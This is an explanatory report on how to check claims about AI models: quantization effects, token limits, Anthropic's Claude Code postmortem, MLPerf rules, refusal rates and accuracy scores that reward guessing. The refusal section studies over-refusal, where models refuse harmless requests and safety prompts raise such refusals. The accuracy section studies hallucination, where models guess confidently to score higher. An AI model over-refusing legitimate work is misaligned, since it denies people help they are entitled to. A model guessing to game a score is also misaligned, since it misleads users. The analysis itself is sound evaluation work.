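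### Lower precision: the same average from different answers

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. *Quantization* rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits, so the processor has less data to fetch. In the tests by Bhimani and colleagues, going from 16 bits to 4 cut the time between tokens for a single user by 60–65%, more than adding a second computer did. They recommend trying quantization first if quality permits, but they did not measure quality.

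The speed gain depends on load. For one 27-billion-parameter model, going from 8-bit to 4-bit precision cut the time between tokens for a single user from 130 to 84 ms, but maximum throughput stayed at about 81 tokens per second.

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues showed that a compressed model can match the original's accuracy while many answers *flip* from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons. The typical share of questions that flipped was about five times the typical net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right.

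Singh also used 1,000 math problems to compare two ways of rounding the same model to 4 bits. The two versions scored 74.3% and 73.7%, but only the first was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second on 8.5%. Both methods use a sample of text to decide how to round, and drawing a different sample reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons.

Flips that cancel out may be harmless, because users as a group lose nothing if every question matters equally. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier research in which the damage fell disproportionately on questions where the full model already had low confidence, so many flips are probably between answers that were nearly tied. Rounding differences between two runs of the original model would also produce some flips, and an engineer should measure that background rate before attributing flips to quantization. But a customer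 who has tested a model on their own cases has a problem if one in eleven answers goes from right to wrong.

More worryingly, the flips may not cancel on other tasks. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models with five kinds of quantization. Rounding to 8 bits lowered average accuracy by less than a point. The 4-bit methods lowered it by 1.8 to 6.9 points, and by much more when the models had to find facts in very long texts. The losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English.

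The averages did not show how much the results differed between models. One popular 4-bit method lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points on a multilingual search through long texts, but raised that of Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size, by 0.6 points. When asked to write biographies, Llama gave no checkable facts in 52% of its answers at 4 bits, compared with 29% at 16 bits.

Quantization seems to reduce accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that one 32-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy on GSM8K, 1.4 points on harder math problems and 4.2 points on math competition problems. The 4.2-point loss is only about five questions in 120, so it would be weak evidence alone, but *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also found larger losses on harder math and in smaller models.

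Verma's results show that a small test can suggest a pattern that isn't there. A 4-bit version of one model did about as well as the original on general knowledge and math but solved five fewer of 164 programming problems. Even if only five results changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16. When Verma repeated the comparison with a model from another family, the 4-bit version did slightly better than the original on programming.

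Quantization can also make answers longer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that rounding a small reasoning model to 3 bits lowered its accuracy and, in one case, lengthened its reasoning by 32%. With an answer that much longer, generating each token 1.5 times as fast would make the whole answer arrive only 1.14 times as fast. Larger models were less affected.

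A vendor who wants to show that a compressed model is as good as the original can use the non-inferiority test from the previous section, usually with a limit in both directions. For the two 4-bit versions above, Singh calculates that confirming a difference of less than 2 points would take about 2,730 questions. Singh also examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with an acceptable difference stated beforehand, and none with question-by-question results released for the tasks in the claim.

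### Saving tokens can raise the cost of a correct answer

A length limit saves money only if the model can still finish its answers. Verma gave one model all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K and varied the maximum number of tokens per answer. The last column divides average tokens by accuracy, which gives the tokens used per correct answer.

| Limit, in tokens | Average tokens used | Accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
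|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 235 | 51.6% | 456 |
| 512 | 286 | 92.0% | 311 |
| 1,024 | 290 | 93.3% | 311 |
| 4,096 | 293 | 93.2% | 315 |

Cutting the token limit from 1,024 to 256 reduced the tokens per answer by 19% but raised the tokens per correct answer by 46%, because many answers were cut off before the model reached a result. In a closely matching run, Verma found that the 256-token limit cut off 59% of answers. Raising the limit above 1,024 tokens made almost no difference to cost or accuracy because the model rarely used the extra tokens.

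A model told to be brief can still finish its answer, but it may leave out steps or explanations that it would have used later. A test that counts cut-off answers won't detect this. Lowering reasoning effort has a similar effect, since the model spends fewer tokens working through a problem before it answers. Engineers need to test both changes on problems where the extra tokens matter, because easy questions may show no loss.

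Dropping old parts of a conversation from the context means the processor doesn't have to store or reread them. Answers get worse only when the model later needs something from those parts, so a test made of single questions can't detect the problem.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic changed all three of these in Claude Code, a coding assistant that reads and edits a developer's files and runs programs. Its postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains how each change made the product worse. The faults were in the software around the model and did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

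On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On April 7, the company reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

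On March 26, Anthropic tried to make old Claude Code sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of a recent conversation to avoid reprocessing it. After an hour of inactivity, that copy would be gone and the servers would have to reprocess everything, so Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once, at that point.

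Because of a bug, the software deleted the model's record of its reasons on every later turn too. The model kept working with less and less of that record and became forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the servers could no longer reuse their processed copy of it. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. When engineers later asked two models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

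On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot, and added word limits to Claude Code's standing instructions. The limits were 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested internally for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it chose. During its investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing the instructions one line at a time. On one evaluation, the word limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed them on April 20.

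Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or give its size. When a company runs many evaluations, one may well show a 3% drop by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes this less likely. Removing the instruction was still sensible, since it was easy and the company had other ways to reduce wordiness.

The three changes call for different remedies. Lowering the effort was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic had measured both quantities but underestimated how much the loss would matter to users. The repeated deletion was a bug with no benefit, and fixing it improved quality without giving up the intended saving. The word limits were a hidden cost in this report's sense, because the company thought they wouldn't lower quality and its evaluations didn't cover the tasks where quality fell.

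From outside the company, the three problems looked like one vague decline because they affected different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user's analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that Claude used to read several files before an edit but had started editing with much less preparation. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. Laurenzo dated the shift to between late February and early March, so it may have begun before the first of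 the three changes.

Nolan also reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and was weakening its models to save it. Anthropic denied this and said in its postmortem that it made the changes to reduce long delays, the cost of resuming sessions and wordiness. Outsiders can't determine the motive, but the quality loss doesn't depend on it.

Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the standing instructions, and to keep testing the effect of each line. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence.

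### How MLPerf limits what counts as fast

MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, counts a system's throughput only if its answers are accurate enough. Some of the tests also limit delay. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which introduced the tests, divides them into scenarios because performance can vary drastically between kinds of use.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes the two test scenarios that matter most for large servers. In the *offline* scenario, the system gets all its requests at the start and has no delay limit. In the *server* scenario, requests arrive at random, and the score is the highest arrival rate at which 99% of them meet a delay limit.

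According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, every test has a fixed dataset and a quality target. In the Closed division, all entrants must use the same model, so nobody can win by substituting a smaller one. The Open division allows other models and retraining.

For the Llama 2 70B model, *Benchmark Suite Results* lists these requirements in version 5.1, from September 2025:

- The answers must score at least 99% of what the model achieves at 32-bit precision, or 99.9% in a stricter version of the test. The score measures how many words and phrases match a reference answer.
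- The answers must average more than 90% of the reference length of 294 tokens. Without this rule, a system could finish more requests by writing less.
- In the server scenario, the first token must arrive within 2 seconds and later tokens no more than 200 ms apart.

MLPerf Inference has an *interactive* scenario with tighter delay limits. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that version 5.1 extended it to more models, and *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* reports that version 6.0, from April 2026, added it for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that in the newest round, version 6.1 from September 2026, better software got much more performance out of existing hardware. Manufacturers evidently had not been using its full capacity.

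The DeepSeek-R1 results in version 6.0 show how much a delay limit can reduce throughput. NVIDIA reported 2.49 million tokens per second offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario, or 38% less. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* lists both figures for the same type of system. The interactive figure was 0.25 million, but it may come from a smaller system, so the tighter limits may not explain the whole drop.

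These rules block the simplest ways to gain speed by making a service worse for users. But an average score on one dataset can still hide flips, and it is weak evidence of quality on long documents or in other languages. MLCommons has since started a separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which is meant to measure complete services under real traffic, according to StorageReview. NVIDIA (2026) published its first results in November, with an emphasis on AI agents whose conversation histories grow with every turn.

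### A checklist for a claimed speed-up

1. What changed, and could it alter the answers? If a release combines several changes, test it with each one removed.
2. What load, prompt length and answer length did the vendor use? Ask for results at several loads, including the one you expect.
3. How long do users wait for the first token and between tokens? Look at the slowest 1% as well as the average.
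4. How many requests per second meet the delay limits that your users need? Vary the limits a little to see whether the result depends on them.
5. Does the whole task finish sooner? Count longer reasoning, repeated attempts and the time people spend correcting mistakes.
6. How many answers went from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right? Give both versions the same questions, and decide beforehand how large a loss you would accept.
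7. Did the quality test include the hardest problems, the longest inputs, every important language and sessions resumed after a break?
8. How many answers hit a length limit, and how many tokens does each correct answer take?
9. Did the vendor test the exact version that users will get, with the same instructions and default settings?
10. If quality fell, is there a bug to fix or a trade-off to accept? For a trade-off, let users choose the setting if possible, but pick the default carefully, because most of them will keep it.

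## Checking a refusal rate

A model that refuses every request never gives harmful help, so any developer can raise the reported share of harmful requests its model refuses by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. This hurts people whose harmless requests the model also refuses. Anyone judging a higher refusal rate needs two error rates from the same version of the model: the share of harmful requests it answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses. Simple arithmetic can then show whether the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just became more reluctant to answer.

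### Refusal as a threshold

*Signal detection theory* is a way to analyze yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) traces it to work by Green and colleagues in 1966. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, because a crime novelist's request can sound more alarming than a careful criminal's. A real model may not compute a single score, but the theory is useful as long as the model behaves roughly as if it did.

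If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the *separation*, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 2, the model needs a threshold of 0.72 to refuse 90% of harmful requests, and about 24% of harmless requests also score above that. To refuse 99% of harmful requests, the threshold has to drop to −0.33. That is below the average harmless score, so the model also refuses 63% of harmless requests.

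| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused, d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 24% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 36% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 86% | 54% | 18% |

Changing the threshold moves the model up or down one column. Plotted as a graph, each column is a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, the trade-off frontier for that separation. Each extra percentage point of harmful requests refused adds more over-refusal than the last. At a separation of 2, it adds an average of about 1.1 points as the share of harmful requests refused rises from 80% to 90%, and 6.7 points as it rises from 95% to 99%. Better discrimination moves the model to a column further right, where it can reduce both errors.

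Anyone who has both refusal rates can estimate the separation:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(24%) is −0.71. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 24% of harmless ones. Its separation is 1.28 − (−0.71), or about 2. If an update refuses 95% and 36%, the separation is still about 2, and the developer has only moved the threshold for refusing. If it refuses 95% and 9%, the separation rises to about 3, and the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

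You can't tell these cases apart from the refusal rate for harmful requests alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity *jailbreaks* (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain would have raised over-refusal from about 4% to 26% if the separation had stayed at 2, but over-refusal would have stayed at about 4% if the separation had risen to 3.1.

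A *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request, seems mostly to move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering. At a typical separation of 2.4, the average shift corresponds to refusing about 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and about 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%. More detailed safety instructions also increased refusals without reliably improving the separation. Developers who add such instructions should expect more over-refusal and test for it.

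### When harmful requests are rare

Gupta and Tanwisuth's main test set had 600 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. Harmless requests make up a much larger share of what ordinary users ask, which changes the total harm done by each kind of error.

Suppose one request in 100 is harmful and the separation is 2. Out of 10,000 requests, a model that refuses 90% of the harmful ones refuses 90 harmful requests and about 2,340 harmless ones. If it refuses 99% instead, it refuses nine more harmful requests and about 3,880 more harmless ones, or roughly 430 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one.

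Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each kind of error does. Suppose one harmful answer does as much damage as 1,000 needless refusals. The policy that does the least damage is then to refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The table shows the resulting refusal rates.

| Share of requests that are harmful | d′ = 2: harmful refused, harmless refused | d′ = 3: harmful refused, harmless refused |
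|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98%, 56% | 99%, 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84%, 16% | 93%, 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 44%, 2% | 77%, 1% |

A developer who sets the threshold for a share of 1 in 100 when the true share is 1 in 1,000 causes about 80% more total damage than necessary. Once the threshold is correct, raising the separation from 2 to 3 would cut the remaining damage by more than half.

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and no single figure fits every topic. Detailed help with a biological weapon could do more damage than millions of refusals, while an offensive joke might do less damage than ten refusals. A developer therefore has good reason to accept much more over-refusal in virology than in comedy.

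The same reasoning supports different thresholds for different users. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained the model so that it can refuse more readily, and on a broader range of topics, when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. If flagged users make harmful requests more often, this can reduce total damage compared with one threshold for everyone, because the decision uses evidence that isn't in the request. But legitimate users flagged by mistake, likely including security researchers, would be wrongly refused more often. Those extra refusals would barely raise an over-refusal rate averaged over all users.

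### Why two studies of many models disagree

For years the standard test of over-refusal was XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (which asks how to stop a program written in the Python programming language), and 200 harmful ones for contrast. By 2024 leading models answered nearly all the harmless requests, so the test no longer distinguished between those models.

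Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests and rewrite each one into five that sounded alarming but were harmless. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 harmless requests, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful requests to check for models that answer everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings).

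Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, seem to contradict this. In a May 2026 audit of 21 open models on OR-Bench, they found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and concluded that a model's refusal rate says essentially nothing about its vulnerability to harmful requests. Their models included these four:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
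|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen 2.5 did better than Llama 3 on both counts, and Airavata did worse than both of them on both counts.

Both results are compatible with a trade-off inside every model. Three models with a separation of 2 and different thresholds might refuse 80%, 90% and 95% of harmful requests and 12%, 24% and 36% of harmless ones, so the safest model over-refuses most. Suppose instead that three models have separations of 1, 2 and 3, and each has its threshold halfway between harmful and harmless requests. They would answer 31%, 16% and 7% of harmful requests and refuse the same shares of harmless ones, so the safest model over-refuses least. A mixture of the two sets of models can produce almost any correlation, including zero. "Finding the quantity that pays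 and measuring its fall" describes this general weakness of comparing different systems.

Another difference is that Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model that responds to a hateful question by correcting its premise has neither refused nor given harmful help. The hard subset of OR-Bench contains only requests that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this selection exaggerates the over-refusal of some models.

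The audit's near-zero correlation is fragile too, because it depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.40, the direction a trade-off would produce. The rank correlation across all 21 models, the measure Cui and colleagues used for theirs, is about −0.31. With so few models, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate trade-off to a moderate link in the opposite direction.

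Experiments on a single model are better evidence of a trade-off. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling models to be both helpful and safe, all four models they tested refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 55 points more of the hard harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. Relative to the increase in harmful requests refused, the increase in hard harmless requests refused was about three times as large for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for Mistral Large, under the same instruction.

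Neither study covers the models most people use now. Of the 21 models in the audit, 17 are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 and 2024. Newer open models appear to be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On one set of 850 requests, Gupta and Tanwisuth measured a separation of 1.82 for Qwen 2 7B and 2.94 for the newer and larger Qwen 3.6 35B. If both refused 90% of harmful requests, the older model would refuse about 30% of harmless ones and the newer about 5%.

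Gupta and Tanwisuth also give separations of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but they tested each model on only 28 to 30 requests, too few to rank them. They also count anything other than an outright refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model that declines the dangerous part of a request and offers a safe alternative scores lower than one that refuses the whole request.

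### Borderline requests and partial answers

A locksmith and a burglar can type the same question. A model that sees only the question must treat them alike, so even better training can only partly separate harmful requests from legitimate ones.

Differences in wording make the overlap larger than it has to be. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) used five paraphrases of each of 2,000 borderline requests and found that models often accept one version and refuse another. Overall refusal rates don't show this inconsistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the requests, but 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded the study's cutoff for severe inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The inconsistency score relies partly on each model's own internal numbers, so it compares models only roughly. Still, this kind of random variation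 is worth removing. If training reduced the spread of suspicion scores by a third without changing the averages, a separation of 2 would become 3.

OpenAI stopped treating refusal of borderline requests as a yes-or-no choice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a question about igniting a fireworks material from a distance, both asking for the same technical details. The company's o3 model, trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

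*Safe-completion training* judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores a response's safety and another its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general overview might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so its reward is close to 0. The helpfulness grader also gives credit for explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative, which encourages the model to do so when it can't answer.

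OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers than the refusal-trained model to *dual-use* requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and was about as safe on plainly malicious ones. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful than the other model's in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, gave safe responses 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points more often on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

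This looks like a real improvement in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, though the evidence has gaps. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious requests. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice or good alternatives a higher one, so the test rewards much the same behavior as the training did. Yuan and colleagues also averaged helpfulness only over responses that their automated grader judged safe, so if two models fail on different requests, their averages cover different requests. On malicious requests for help with illegal acts, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. They don't give a plain over-refusal rate, so their results are hard to compare with those from OR-Bench.

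Other researchers have tried to improve the responses on either side of the refusal threshold without moving it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes refusals more explanatory and constructive, which makes each mistaken refusal less harmful without necessarily changing how many there are. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work directly on how well models that read both text and images separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They built 10,115 pairs in which the same question is harmless with one image and harmful with another. A model can't get both right by reacting to alarming words, because the words are identical. They report a better balance between safety and over-refusal in three models.

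Whether safety training improves a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones may depend on the details of the training. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied one type of weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair, the copied weights restored refusals of 19 out of 30 harmful requests but also caused refusals of 11 out of 30 harmless ones. In the other pair, they restored refusals of 21 out of 30 harmful requests and caused no refusals of harmless ones, but that comparison included only five harmless requests.

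### What the laboratories report

Leading developers publish a *system card* with each major model, describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's cards give both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, so readers can see where one rate improved at the expense of the other.

According to *Section 8*, which summarizes part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. It refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71%. The difference looks mostly like a higher threshold for refusing. The formula gives a separation of 5.3 for Mythos Preview and 4.9 for Opus 4.6, so the newer model may also be slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but such estimates are unreliable when errors are this rare. Nearly all of the drop in harmless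 responses to harmful requests came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A fault that large in one category calls for a targeted fix rather than making the model more cautious about everything.

The change went the other way with Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review posted on LessWrong, notes that the model handled 99.78% of harmful requests safely but refused 0.23% of harmless ones, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The reviewer considers this acceptable, especially if users can talk the model out of a mistaken refusal. That makes over-refusal less harmful, but a malicious user can offer the same explanations.

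Later cards report mixed results. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests of its coding assistant, but also over-refused more. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but Anthropic says it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website. Given what Gupta and Tanwisuth found, a reader should also want the over-refusal rate with those instructions in place.

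Very low error rates also take a lot of data to track. Detecting a rise in over-refusal from 0.06% to 0.12% would take about 39,000 harmless requests per version, by the formula for separate samples given earlier. Harder tests need fewer cases because models make more mistakes on them, and Anthropic has added harder sets of both harmful and harmless requests.

### Graders and test prompts

Refusals are much easier to recognize than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the same responses. Across the audited models, the correlation between the two graders' rates was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11% of harmful requests on a hate-speech test according to one grader, and 1.12% according to the other. The graders disagreed mostly about answers with disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning at the start.

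A person checked 105 of the automated labels that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for leading models and agreed with 72. Most of the disagreements involved responses that gave safe, limited help. Safe completions produce more such responses, so they may be making the harder of the two error rates even harder to measure. A developer who changes graders between versions could report a tenfold change in harmful compliance without changing the model.

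The choice of test matters at least as much. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of the requests that Al Hasan and Biswas counted as harmless in XSTest. Teuken 7B, another audited model, refused 4.6% in OR-Bench and 11.1% in XSTest. Neither test estimates how often models refuse real users, because both consist of requests that people or models wrote to provoke mistakes. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench that way because ordinary requests produce very few refusals.

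An average can also hide differences between the groups that prompts mention. On the hate-speech test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 4.2% overall.

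A company that runs its own service can check its refusal rate better by having people review random samples of real refusals and of real answers on sensitive topics. The refusals show which harmless requests the model blocks and who makes them. Harmful answers are rarer and harder to find, so the company still needs a separate set of harmful test requests, including disguised ones. It can then weight the rates of refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones by how common each kind of request is in its traffic.

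## Checking an accuracy score that does not penalize guessing

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a model gets no credit for declining a question when it doesn't know the answer. Here accuracy is the reported metric, and the linked quantity is how far users can trust the answers they get. To tell whether a higher score reflects more knowledge or more guessing, a reader needs the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions from the same test.

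### Why guessing always pays

If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing raises the average score whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses 3,650 such birthdays gains about 10 points and produces about 3,640 false dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

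OpenAI also gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy was two percentage points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

A later experiment shows how much of that lead came from guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave SimpleQA to GPT-5-mini with and without an instruction to make its best guess. The instruction raised the share of right answers from 16.0% to 21.8% and the share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, adding nearly ten wrong answers for each extra right one. With it, GPT-5-mini slightly overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction.

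Most well-known tests have this flaw. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

### A penalty that sets the confidence needed to answer

The 2025 paper proposes a scoring rule with a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For a model whose answer has probability p of being right,

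average score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points on average and should abstain. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary accuracy, while 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and 0.9 a penalty of 9.

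Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the penalty, as in those exams, so that a model can adjust to it.

### Two models on the same 100 questions

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 24 | 5 |
| Abstained | 16 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
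| Right minus wrong (penalty of 1) | 36 | 50 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −12 | 40 |
| Share of non-correct responses that are wrong | 60% | 11% |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 29% | 8% |

Model A does better on accuracy but worse on every other measure. With a penalty of 3, it scores below a model that abstains on every question, which gets 0.

A has five more right answers than B and 19 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than 5/19, or about a quarter, as much harm as a right answer does good. You can do the same division with any two published results and then ask whether your users would accept that tradeoff. Someone collecting ideas for a quiz might, since they will look everything up anyway, but someone checking a drug dose would not.

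### Error against the share of questions answered

The counts don't show whether B has more knowledge than A or just a higher threshold for answering. To find out, an evaluator can have each model attach a confidence to every answer, then sort the answers from most to least confident and release them in that order. At each point, the evaluator records the share of questions answered, called *coverage*, and the share of released answers that are wrong, called *selective risk*. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a curve that usually rises, because the answers added later have lower confidence.

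Model A has 84% coverage and 29% error, and Model B has 60% coverage and 8% error. We can compare them at the same coverage by scoring only A's 60 most confident answers per 100 questions. If five are wrong, A matches B, and the gap in the table came from A answering more questions. If only two are wrong, A is the better model at this coverage, and its developer has set it to answer too readily. If fifteen are wrong, B's confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are right, or B has more knowledge. If A's confidence carried no information about correctness, its error rate would be 29% at every coverage level, and about 17 of the 60 would be wrong.

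In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) measured several points on such a curve for eleven models, using 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each model listed the information it needed, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the average rating reached a threshold. The figures are averages over the models, and the first row is for ordinary step-by-step reasoning with no option to abstain.

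| Confidence required | Questions answered | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.1% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 11.2% |
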